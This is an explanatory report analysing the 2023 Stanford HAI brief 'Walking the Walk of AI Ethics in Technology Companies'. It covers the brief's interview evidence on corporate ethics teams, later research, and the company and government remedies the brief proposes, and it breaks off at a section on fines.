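# "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies": the 2023 Stanford HAI policy brief and its recommendations

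## The brief and the interviews behind it

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* is a six-page policy brief by Sanna J. Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published it on 7 December 2023. It is about ethics workers, whom technology companies employ to find and reduce harms from their AI products. The authors argue that many companies have released AI principles but relatively few have changed how they operate as a result. They attribute this gap to launch schedules, performance metrics and frequent reorganizations, and look mainly to government regulation to close it.

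The occupation grew in response to the "techlash", the public turn against large technology firms that the *Financial Times* chose as its word for 2018. After scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, Congress called executives to testify. Companies responded by publishing principles, hiring social scientists and assigning engineers to build tools that measure fairness. Critics soon asked whether these efforts affected the products.

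Ali and her co-authors had already presented their evidence in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a ten-page paper for FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Chicago in June 2023. A few days after the conference, HAI published a news article, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), in which Ali explained the study and proposed remedies. The paper, the article and the brief all draw on the same interviews, but their advice differs. Ali's advice in the article is for companies and covers authority, rewards and early review, while the brief's recommendations are mostly for governments. The paper contains much more theory and method than either, and only a few lines of advice. The proposals in the article are Ali's own, and her co-authors did not necessarily endorse them in the December brief.

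HAI aims its publications at policymakers, industry leaders and civil society, and states in the brief that the views are the authors' own. Two of the authors had worked in the technology industry. According to her biography at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Ali did user-experience research at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest before she began her doctorate in communication at Stanford. Her dissertation was on AI ethics in technology corporations. By December 2023 she was a policy analyst at the Cyber Policy Center and at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. Smart was a researcher in Google's Responsible AI Impact Lab. Christin was an associate professor of communication at Stanford and directed its Digital Civil Society Lab, while Katila was a professor of management science and engineering and directed the university's entrepreneurship center.

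Smart's job at Google meant that one of the four knew the work first-hand but also had an employer with a stake in the results. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as evidence of the risks of speaking up. Ali and colleagues disguise the names of employers in the paper, so an outsider cannot tell how many interviewees came from Google or any other company. But Ali conducted every interview herself, so nobody had to describe an employer's failings to a Google researcher.

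Stanford HAI published the brief and, according to its page for the brief, covered part of the cost with one of its seed grants, which are small awards for early work (Stanford HAI, 2023). In the announcement of the 2021 recipients, James Landay, an associate director of the institute, explained that larger funders usually want proof that an idea is viable and that seed grants help researchers reach that point (Stanford HAI, 2021). An exploratory study of 25 people suits that purpose well, but it is a weaker basis for national policy, a limit that much of this report examines.

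### Four terms

An ethics team is a company unit of ethics workers, most often called "Responsible AI" or "Trust and Safety". In the HAI interview, Ali says such a team can in theory deal with problems in training data, find and apply fairness fixes to a model after training, or judge whether people can understand a model's workings well enough for its intended use. The ethics team usually advises the product team, which decides whether to launch. The product team consists of the engineers who build the product and the manager who controls their time and budget.

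Critics of these arrangements most often accuse companies of ethics washing. Ali and colleagues take their definition from the journalist Khari Johnson, who used the term in 2019 to mean fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in AI that treats people equitably. The charge is hard to establish from outside because it concerns motive. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics workers may lack authority because companies intended their role to be symbolic. But they also call it "overly simplistic" to treat ethics work as purely for show, because some ethics interventions do go through.

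They prefer the concept of decoupling, a gap between an organization's stated policy, its daily practice and the results. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders. The paper gives the example of a school whose principal announces a policy to improve teaching. The principal is seldom in the classroom, so whether lessons change depends on each teacher. Even if the teachers comply, the school may play down its measures of achievement, so that nobody can see whether the new methods help pupils learn.

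The policy in that example can fail in two ways. If the teachers carry on as before, there is a gap between policy and practice. If they follow the policy faithfully but the pupils learn no more than they did, the gap is between means and ends. A technology company has the first gap when its executives publish a principle of fairness but a product team never consults the fairness specialists. It has the second when it holds an ethics review so close to launch that the product ships almost unchanged.

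Ali and her co-authors consider AI ethics especially prone to the gap between means and ends. They draw on Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argued in 2012 that pressure for transparency has made it embarrassing for an organization to ignore its own policy. Organizations then tend to carry out the policy without tying it to results, especially where results are hard to measure. Fairness in a machine-learning model is hard to measure. Yet much of what the interviewees reported was failure to follow policy at all, with product teams that declined to work with ethics staff. The difference matters for regulation, because a law that requires ethics reviews can close the gap between policy and practice without narrowing the gap between means and ends. The brief leaves out the word "decoupling" and mentions a disconnect between means and ends in one place and a gap between policy and practice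 in another, without distinguishing the two.

An "ethics entrepreneur", as the authors use the term, is an ethics worker who must win change by persuasion because the job carries no authority. The term adapts "institutional entrepreneur", a sociological term for someone who tries to establish a new way of doing things within an existing order. Such a person has to point out a failing in the organization, argue for a remedy and gather enough allies to get it adopted. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Dave, worked in Trust and Safety. Before a presentation, he would ask around to learn whose opinion counted on the product team so that he could get that person to attend.

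The concept of institutional entrepreneurs fits the ethics workers in the study imperfectly. Ali and colleagues quote the sociologist Paul DiMaggio, who defines such entrepreneurs as "organized actors with sufficient resources". The ethics workers had the same task, but they mostly acted alone and with too few resources. Ali and colleagues warn against relying on individuals to bring about structural change.

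### How Ali and her co-authors did the study

To learn the field, the group spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, some online and some in person. They then built a spreadsheet of 85 professionals to interview, gradually adding names to vary position, background and type of company. They found more people through referrals from interviewees and LinkedIn's automated recommendations. In all, they contacted more than 150 people by email and social media.

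Twenty-five people agreed to talk, fewer than one in six of those asked. Many of the others declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, company lawyers had advised against it, or they were concerned about their privacy. Some gave no reason. Ali interviewed the 25 by video for 30 to 70 minutes each, using prepared topics but free to ask follow-up questions. She recorded 21 of the interviews. The other four people thought a recording was too risky for their position, so she took detailed notes.

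Twenty-four of the interviewees held graduate degrees. Sixty percent identified as men and about half as white, and most were between their late twenties and mid-forties. Their job titles included researcher, engineer and program manager. Some were doctoral students who had worked in companies, including one who had interned for three months. The employers were technology and consulting firms with staffs ranging from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands, so the study does not cover start-ups.

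In the brief, Ali and colleagues write that they interviewed "25 AI ethics practitioners", but according to the paper, four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Ali sought out these four to learn how ethics workers look to the people around them. The HAI interview gives the right figure, 21 current or former members of responsible AI initiatives, which matches the number of recordings only by coincidence. The brief's error is small, but it leaves out a useful feature of the design, since the four were the only interviewees with no professional interest in strengthening ethics teams.

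A director at a large technology company, whom the paper calls Siva, told Ali that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He argued that small teams could not audit every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also denied ever noticing an ethics problem around a launch. The paper treats the conversation as first-hand evidence of missing support from leadership, and points out that academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. That is a fair reply to his denial, but it does not answer his point about scale, which any proposal for universal ethics review has to address.

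Outside the interviews, the researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms and asked about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Ten acquaintances are not a representative sample, and the researchers leave the question to future studies, but the replies suggest that some ethics teams may be almost unknown to the people they are supposed to advise.

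### What 25 interviews can support

Interviews of this kind are a good way to learn how an obstacle works. Ali could ask an ethics worker what happened after a product manager refused a request, who had the final word and what the worker tried next. A survey with fixed answers would capture little of this, and the companies' public statements would capture none. When people in different firms describe the same sequence of events, that is decent evidence that it really happens and isn't just the result of one bad manager.

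The interviews cannot show how common the obstacles are. The researchers selected people for variety, which is a sensible way to find out what kinds of trouble exist but not to estimate a rate. In the paper they mostly write that "many" or "multiple" participants raised a point, and an exact count would still describe only 25 people. They also did not sample companies. The brief states that relatively few companies have institutionalized meaningful change, and the interviews make this claim plausible but cannot establish it.

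Several features of the study could also have skewed the answers. Ali told participants that she was interested in barriers and challenges, which would encourage them to talk about those. Ethics workers also have an evident interest in getting more authority and money for their work. The effect of the refusals is harder to judge. People who declined to be interviewed may have had worse stories and stricter contracts, or they may have been content and seen no reason to take a risk. The paper has no limitations section.

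The two accounts of how theory entered the study do not quite agree either. In the paper, Ali and colleagues describe asking fairly open questions, drawing themes from the answers, and then rereading the material with the theory of decoupling in mind. In the HAI interview, Ali says she hypothesized beforehand that policies and product teams would be decoupled, and that many of her predictions "panned out". A successful prediction would be stronger evidence for the theory than a fit found afterwards, but the paper, which is the fuller and more careful source, supports only the claim that the theory fit afterwards.

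The interviews provide the least evidence about remedies. Ali did not compare companies before and after a reform, or measure whether any product did less harm. A small minority of participants worked where development began with a formal impact assessment, a structured review of whom a product could harm and how. They usually liked it, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the assessments reduced harm. The evidence on regulation is also limited. When people in a largely unregulated industry say that fines would make executives pay attention, they are making a forecast, though a well-informed one. The authors noticed that their highly educated interviewees tended to move from what they had seen to general views about the field, and they tried to keep the two apart in their analysis.

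Other research makes up for some of these weaknesses. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants, so the Stanford study is of ordinary size for its field. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, which makes it very unlikely that the brief's central complaint is an accident of whom Ali happened to reach. The review is weaker evidence of how widespread the problem is, since most of these studies share her method and would share its biases, and about 80 percent of them include participants from the United States. The literature also offers little evidence on remedies, as the review found only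 two controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues count 34 studies of industry practice from 2019, 2020 and 2022 alone. Ali and her co-authors nonetheless call their work "one of the first" empirical investigations of AI ethics on the ground. That claim holds up better for their narrower subject, how a company's structure undermines its own ethics staff. More important for readers today, the interviews took place before mid-May 2023, when the paper went online. Deng and colleagues find that studies from 2023 onward describe more specialized roles, more routine fairness testing and more internal rules than earlier ones, though complaints that ethics work gets low priority persist.

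## How the brief summarizes the findings

Ali and her co-authors summarize their findings in little more than a page of the brief. They describe three obstacles: ethics workers lack institutional support, product launches take priority over ethics, and companies base decisions on performance metrics that ethics work can rarely match. Most of the interview evidence for these obstacles is in the paper, where every interviewee has a pseudonym.

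### Responsibility without authority

Ethics workers told Ali that product teams were mostly agreeable, and Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics-related jobs at several companies, recalled people saying they were happy to help. The main problem arose when helping required a sacrifice. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at a large technology company, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if its concerns got in the way of a launch, because senior leaders had no incentive to. Ayesha, another doctoral student with experience at several companies, gave executives some credit because her team would not have existed without their support. But she thought the team still needed them to provide staff and time, make early reviews compulsory, and let ethics workers require changes before a launch.

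Without that authority, ethics workers depended on goodwill. Ali and colleagues report that ethics workers collaborated most closely with product teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or frustrated. This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, but products whose makers worry least about harm may get the least scrutiny as a result. Siva, the director who saw no need for his company's fairness team, is an example of such a maker.

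Ethics workers also take on personal risk. Companies tend to evaluate and promote employees for what they add to the main business metrics, so a person who delays a launch to investigate a possible harm may hurt their own career. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, said that being loud about "putting more brakes on" was risky because the process made no room for it. Ayesha, who is Black, observed that the people most committed to the work often came from marginalized groups, and that their own experience of discrimination gave the work a different weight. Some of the pushback she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, but she felt that her position obliged her to answer it diplomatically.

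### Launches come first

Product managers control the time and money that ethics work needs. John, an interviewee who dealt with compliance staff, listed typical requests: funds to replace a faulty dataset or relabel an existing one, and people to run a fairness evaluation. If the company had not set money aside, ethics workers sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its project budget. Executives set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Sam found that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time.

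Late consultation makes the conflict worse. Product teams often approached ethics workers after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when fixes had to be rushed and were sometimes no longer feasible. This probably reinforces the belief that ethics staff delay launches, which gives the next team a reason to put off asking. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that early contact would remove most of the anger, and wondered why teams came so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies separate ethics work from product development because product development serves the core business, while ethics work is a response to outside pressure.

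Kate dealt with this by changing her vocabulary. She rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded words. Instead, she used the product team's jargon and offered to help make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. This tactic only works for changes that the product team would recognize as improvements. Several interviewees brought up a case in which the right solution was not to use AI for the feature at all. An appeal to quality is unlikely to persuade a team whose job is to ship that feature.

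### Metrics that ethics cannot match

Many technology companies use a "North Star metric", a main number such as engagement or revenue, and give individual teams smaller targets that contribute to it. Some product teams assumed that any fairness measure would make their models less accurate or cost them revenue. Dave, the Trust and Safety worker, often heard this concern but said his suggestions had not made models worse. Ethics workers still had to spend time reassuring these teams before they could discuss the actual problem.

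James faced a much higher burden of proof. He was a doctoral student interning at a large company that made its money from engagement, and his team studied whether the company should deliberately add friction to its AI products to make them more responsible. To win the argument, the team had to link the platform to real-world harm so firmly that executives would expect to lose more money by leaving the product alone than by throttling it. The team was at a disadvantage from the start because such companies routinely track engagement, while the harm lay partly in the future and the company's data systems were poorly suited to finding it. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship, and without it the default was to leave the product as it was.

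Fairness metrics did not solve the problem either. One interviewee recommended toolkits that compare how well a model performs for different demographic groups, and engineers asked him whether the passing score was 80 or 85 percent. Often neither the law nor anyone at the company provided a clear answer. In the paper, Ali and colleagues add that searching for metrics takes time ethics workers could spend on practices likely to help, even though the goal may not be measurable.

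### What the brief changes and leaves out

The paper has a different list of three barriers: product launches, metrics and frequent reorganizations. It treats personal risk as a consequence of these barriers. The brief includes both reorganizations and personal risk in its first obstacle, the lack of institutional support.

The evidence on reorganizations again comes mainly from James, who had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not access the institutional knowledge that would have kept him from repeating old projects. He blamed a culture that treats staff like an A/B test, an experiment in which a company shows users two versions of a page and keeps the one that performs better. The brief connects this culture to Agile development, a style of managing software work that favors small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction.

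The brief's arrangement is easier for a policymaker to use. Governments are unlikely to regulate how often a company reshuffles its teams, but they can protect employees or require reviews, and a list that starts with powerless ethics workers leads to those measures. However, the arrangement does not show which problems cause the others. If launch schedules and metrics produce the risk, protecting workers from retaliation does not address its source, and a company can still ignore a worker it may not dismiss. The brief also omits that some companies reorganize constantly as a matter of policy. A law requiring those companies to set up ethics teams would not, by itself, preserve the working relationships those teams depend on.

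Some claims are also firmer in the brief than in the paper. Ali and colleagues write in the brief that reorganizations "disrupt crucial peer relationships", but in the paper they infer only that this could happen. They also state in the brief, as a general rule, that recommendations that threaten key metrics require irrefutable quantitative evidence. In the paper, that conclusion comes from James's internship. Some loss of detail is normal in a six-page summary, but policymakers cannot tell from the brief which findings many people reported and which depend heavily on one intern.

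The brief also portrays product teams more harshly. It mentions their resistance to late reviews but omits the general friendliness that ethics workers described. That friendliness matters when choosing a remedy, because if most engineers already sympathize, more ethics training will do little for a team that has no time to act on it.

The brief also omits the researchers' informal check with product managers, in which almost none of the six who replied had heard of an ethics team. The brief says product managers frequently see such teams as a threat to launches or revenue, but that account comes largely from ethics workers, and managers who don't know an ethics team exists can't see it as a threat. If lack of awareness is the more common problem, requiring contact between the two groups might achieve more than giving managers new incentives. Six replies are too few to show which problem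 is more common, but including them would have alerted policymakers that the question was open.

The brief's most significant omission is collective action by employees. In the paper, Ali and colleagues see the growth of organizing among technology workers as a hopeful sign, and they warn against relying on individuals instead of collective action and structural reform. They close the brief by calling committed employees potential "catalysts" for change and telling companies to address their institutional barriers, which keeps the call for structural reform but leaves out collective action. A legislator who reads only the brief will therefore think about how to protect individual employees who speak up, with no prompt to consider employees who organize.

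### Does later research support the diagnosis?

The broadest test so far is a literature review that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the results into themes. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published papers that met the inclusion criteria. The review also draws on the Stanford study, so it is not a fully independent check on that study.

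More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. This counts papers rather than companies, and a paper may report the complaint even if only one participant made it. Still, the details closely match the brief's first two obstacles. In studies as recent as 2024 and 2025, practitioners describe working within timelines and budgets set by product teams or model developers, which often leaves time only for superficial tests of bias. Some say that colleagues avoid responsible AI work because other jobs come with more resources. Deng and colleagues also report that start-ups find it even harder than large companies to support this work, which extends the brief's findings to firms that Ali did not study. Microsoft's researchers might have reason to emphasize the industry's progress, which makes their conclusion that responsible AI remains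 a low priority more credible.

The evidence on metrics has become more mixed. Several recent studies in the review describe companies that count good documentation of model evaluations toward some employees' performance targets, so ethics work can sometimes count in performance metrics that used to exclude it. However, the reviewers also cite a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to defend their models. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning, which leaves a large gap in the literature. Deng and colleagues do not know whether the findings apply to generative AI or to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

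*Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, published by the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2026, covers 200 major technology companies and draws on public disclosures rather than interviews. It found that 77 of the companies had published AI principles and 24 had explained how they govern AI internally, so at least 53 of the 77 had principles but no such explanation. No company showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems, though one that Microsoft commissioned on technologies licensed to law enforcement came close. The brief's statement that "many" companies have principles needs qualification, because well over half of the 200, including Oracle, Uber and Spotify, had published none.

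The World Benchmarking Alliance measures what companies disclose, which is a poor guide to what they do. A company can review its products carefully without publishing the results, or describe a committee that never stops a launch. With that reservation, the pattern extends well beyond technology firms. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report produced with UNESCO, covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors and concludes that many are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalizing accountability and oversight.

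The best later evidence on reorganizations comes from a single company. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people at a large software firm about how their AI products served users with disabilities. All six researchers worked for the firm, which they do not name, and five list Google as their affiliation. Several interviewees had lost their expert contacts when colleagues left or changed teams. One manager had found an accessibility specialist willing to help, but a reorganization and layoffs ended the arrangement. Another remembered a central team that held office hours, but by the time of the interview knew only of self-service tools and templates. The study thus documents the broken relationships that Ali and her co-authors had only inferred, although a study of one company cannot show how common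 they are.

Their study also describes a successful ethics entrepreneur, a user-experience manager who noticed that nobody on a new AI product was responsible for accessibility. She did the job informally for about six months and kept raising the subject until the company created a role for it. The product would have gone without that attention if she had been busier or less persistent. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar dependence on personal conscience among people who design tasks for crowdworkers, the online workers who label hateful or violent material for AI developers. Without outside requirements, the designers relied heavily on their own values to decide how much to warn workers about the content.

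The claim that marginalized workers carry extra risk has the weakest support. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation that appeared online in June 2026, describes "ethical fatigue" among AI practitioners who keep raising fairness in meetings about deadlines and targets. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to represent inclusive views, and one interviewee described becoming "the conscience in the room". This was a supplementary finding from a very small sample (nine people according to the abstract, eleven according to a later chapter). *Organization Matters* (2025) is an interview study of red teaming, in which staff attack an AI model to expose its failures. It includes an account of how work on AI-generated pornography gradually passed from mostly male teams to women.

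Neither study can separate the difficulties of ethics work from those of working in the wider industry. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of AI professionals in many roles, found large differences in workplace experience that disadvantaged under-represented groups. Ayesha may therefore face some of the same problems in any AI job, including one that never requires her to challenge a launch.

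## What companies are asked to change: authority, resources, incentives and early review

The brief gives companies little direct advice. Ali and colleagues write that companies rarely go as far as "adequately resourcing and empowering" the people who work on responsible AI, but the only specific reform they ask companies to adopt is protection for whistleblowers. They raise compulsory early ethics work in a passage about government policy. Ali offers the practical remedies in her June 2023 interview with Stanford HAI, drawing on suggestions from the people she had interviewed.

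The brief's recommendations cover four areas. Authority is the power to require a fix before a release. Resources are the staff, time and money for work such as collecting better data or testing a model for fairness. Incentives are rewards that give product teams a reason to cooperate. Early review means starting ethics work while a team is still designing the product. Suppose an ethics worker discovers that a speech-recognition product fails for people with a certain accent because the training data includes few of them. Authority would let her hold the release until the team fixed the problem, and resources would pay for new recordings. With the right incentives, the product manager would want the fix too. With early review, the ethics worker would have noticed the gap before anyone trained the model.

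### The argument for authority

Ali does not set out her case for authority as a formal argument, but her remarks and the interviews in the paper supply the premises:

1. Persuasion reaches only the product teams that are willing to listen.
2. Companies reward product managers for launching, so a manager close to a deadline has good reason not to listen.
3. No senior manager gains by delaying a launch, so nobody overrules the product manager.
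4. Therefore, ethics workers need formal power to require a fix before release.

The first premise is slightly too strong, since some ethics workers did influence product teams by presenting a problem as one of product quality. But advice without power often fails elsewhere too. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 percent said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The third premise rests mainly on the accounts of interviewees such as Morgan, who saw no vice-president willing to step in.

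Even if all three premises are true, they show only that somebody powerful has to care about the problem, and that person need not be the ethics worker. Ali says a more senior colleague could settle the matter by speaking up, and she blames incentives for their silence. A company could therefore change what it rewards instead of giving ethics workers more authority. The best reason to give them that authority is that finding harms is their job, though they will hesitate to use it if their own promotions depend on launches.

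Dave, the Trust and Safety worker, shows why seniority matters too. He left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to "pull the plug" just before a launch. He thought this put unreasonable pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions. A formal veto would not have relieved that pressure unless someone senior backed it.

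It is also unclear what standard an ethics worker would enforce. Ali acknowledges that experts still disagree about what fairness means, how to measure it and how much is enough. A product manager could reasonably object to a veto that rests on one colleague's judgment. Allowing an appeal to a senior executive would address that objection, but it would return the decision to someone who may gain from the launch.

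### Early review: a product for bail or sentencing

Ali illustrates a better process with a product used in bail or sentencing decisions. The product team completes an impact assessment early in development, and the ethics team reviews it. The product counts as a "sensitive use" because a person's liberty may depend on it. The two teams then assess together whether it could treat some demographic groups unfairly. If it could, the ethics team takes part throughout development. Ali thinks ethics workers might have more resources and authority in that setting. Some interviewees in the paper described a stricter version that also required a committee to approve any sensitive use.

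If the consultation happens just before launch, the product team has already chosen its data, trained the model and committed to a date. If an ethics worker then finds that the model wrongly rates members of one group as dangerous more often than members of other groups, the remedy may be to use different data or predict something else, and either could mean starting again. The team is more likely to make a few small fixes and launch. It is also very late to ask whether courts should use such a product at all.

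Ali and colleagues report that interviewees had good experiences when they joined at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. Early review may be becoming more common. Deng and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI teams looked for bias in their data, and for groups the product might harm, while they were still defining the problem. But an early review can only assess a plan, and a trained model may behave in ways nobody foresaw. A company therefore also needs to test the model before release and give someone the power to act on the result.

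Early sorting also helps address the objection from Siva, the director who said small teams could not audit every product. Under the process Ali describes, every team fills in a form, but only sensitive products get close attention. The main weakness is that the product team supplies the answers on the form.

### Box-ticking

Ali favors this more bureaucratic approach but concedes that it can turn into box-ticking. A product team might commit to the steps it is willing to take and ignore those that require hard thought about ethical issues. Her interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for similar reasons. They thought a checklist could alert expert reviewers, who would then have a deeper conversation with the team, but they did not expect it to correct a product by itself.

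One of the few interviewees whose companies required impact assessments valued them as a way to "catch things" while many colleagues were still learning about the subject. Most of the others described no formal process for AI ethics or contrasted AI ethics with privacy and security, whose established checks many saw as a model. Ali and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that decision-makers find out whether formal procedures in those two fields have benefited society. They also cite research showing that both fields still depend on individual employees to champion them, so formal review may reduce the need for ethics entrepreneurs without ending it.

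Later evidence shows that the risk of box-ticking is real. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied an organization whose governance team offered training, templates and personal coaching in responsible AI. They observed meetings and working sessions for about 22 hours in 2023 and interviewed staff. Data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. The study covers only one organization, but its staff had the support that Ali's interviewees lacked, and that support alone did not lead them to think much about responsible AI.

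The study also helps explain why Ali wants review to be compulsory. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organization required them. People may often ignore a voluntary form and fill in a compulsory one carelessly, but even a carelessly completed form gives a reviewer something to question.

The design of the form can also make a difference. Nahar and colleagues built a tool, modeled on Microsoft's impact assessment, that used a language model to write surprising, severe stories about harm from the user's own product. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary ones, and they found more kinds of harm. The experiment measured immediate reactions, not whether people stay engaged over repeated assessments or change their product as a result.

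### Resources and incentives

Resources are the least developed part of the advice. Ali and her co-authors repeatedly blame a shortage of them, but neither the brief nor the interview proposes a budget or a staffing level. Ali seems to expect formal review to bring resources, but the literature gives reasons to doubt this. Deng and colleagues describe a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organizations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, so the work stayed improvised. Practitioners in other studies feared that a lack of resources was reducing their reviews to box-ticking. A company that requires reviews without paying for them may get the outcome Ali warns about.

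"Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies" assumes that technology companies are unlikely to stop releasing products frequently, so it recommends that they reward product teams for involving ethics staff early. Some interviewees suggested an "ethics champion" bonus for making a product less biased or for canceling one with a serious problem.

To pay the first kind of bonus, a company has to define "less biased" and measure it. This again raises the problem of the engineers who wanted a passing score. If a team's bonus depends on the result, the team has a reason to choose the metric that makes its model look best. The bonus for canceling a product doesn't require measuring bias, but someone still has to judge whether the problem was serious, and the payment would have to compete with everything a team normally gains by launching.

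Rewarding conduct is easier, because a company can check whether a team asked for a review before training its model or made the changes the reviewers requested. Deng and colleagues found that some companies set performance targets of this kind for good documentation. These targets are practical, but because they reward procedure, they too can encourage box-ticking. Dave had once received more ambitious advice, to get the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric related to ethics. He thought this would have "changed everything". Such a metric would get managers' attention, but a poor measure of fairness would do more damage as a company-wide target than as the basis for an occasional bonus.

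### Formal review since 2023

Ali's plan also has to work in companies that pride themselves on having little hierarchy. In the research that Ali and colleagues review, people at Silicon Valley firms reach decisions more through discussion and influence than through rank, and formal rules seem to slow products down. Unlike critics of bureaucracy, Ali argues that where rank counts for little, only a rule can spare ethics workers from having to prove their worth to every team. Large technology companies already accept some rules of this kind. For example, Siva's company already reviewed its launches.

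Companies have since become more willing to apply such rules to AI. In studies from 2024 and 2025, Deng and colleagues found mandatory compliance checklists, internal audits and oversight boards with members from several departments. Some leading firms had written responsible AI criteria into their procurement and product development. Employees had also begun adapting fairness checklists to their own work, a practice earlier studies rarely observed.

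Companies have made less progress on authority than on procedure. Deng and colleagues discuss a proposal for "algorithm review boards", modeled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. They conclude that such bodies remain relatively rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Their advice to companies, which resembles Ali's, calls for ethics checks when a company decides whether to launch, dedicated staff, explicit decision-making power and a set route for raising concerns.

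Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system with many of these features. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned generative AI release, and an automated process directs them to the relevant requirements. A product needs a "Sensitive Uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Ali's bail product would meet the first criterion. Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, which suggests that a large company can overcome Siva's problem of scale. Asking factual questions is also a sensible precaution because teams may see no ethical concerns in their own work.

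Microsoft also promises, in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under its rules for advanced models that it cannot sufficiently reduce. An older Biometric Update article, *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, reports the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. These are Microsoft's own statements, and the number of reviews does not show how often reviewers changed or blocked a release, which would be much better evidence of their authority.

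Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, is skeptical of such systems. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that all four had visible ethics structures, but these were often only advisory when competition was intense. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and news reports, without interviews or internal records. Public controversy was also one criterion for choosing the companies, which made signs of weakened oversight more likely. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, so the study gives little reason to think that Microsoft's reviewers in particular lack influence.

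Meta provides firmer evidence that a company can withdraw authority after granting it. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), human risk assessors used to approve new features before Meta could release them. They assessed AI and other products for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. In most cases, a product team would complete a questionnaire, receive an "instant decision" that listed risks and requirements, and then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, but usually only if the product team asked.

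Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing the results and keeping human experts for new and complex issues. Yet the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Automation could be a good way to handle the volume of reviews if it left experts more time for difficult cases. But Meta also gave product teams, which had the most to gain from a quick launch, more control over when those experts became involved.

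*Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut jobs in its risk organization in October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported cuts at more than 100 people. Michel Protti, who runs privacy and compliance for Meta's products, told staff that the company needed fewer roles because it had moved from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. Meta's privacy reviews stem from a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, so the changes reached even privacy, which many of Ali's interviewees had held up as a model. The assessors had the kind of authority that Ali recommends, but they kept it only until Meta's executives decided otherwise.

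## What governments are asked to do: penalties, standards and protection for ethics workers

The best reason for the brief's appeal to government is that a company can withdraw authority it has granted, as Meta did, but cannot repeal a law. Ali and colleagues propose financial penalties, legal standards for fairness, support for employees who argue against using AI for a feature, whistleblower protection and a requirement to start ethics work early. They cover all of this in about a page, without naming a law, a regulator or the size of a fine.

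In the paper, interviewees wanted company leaders to make early review compulsory. The brief instead discusses the idea under government policy, but doesn't specify who would impose the requirement.

### Fines
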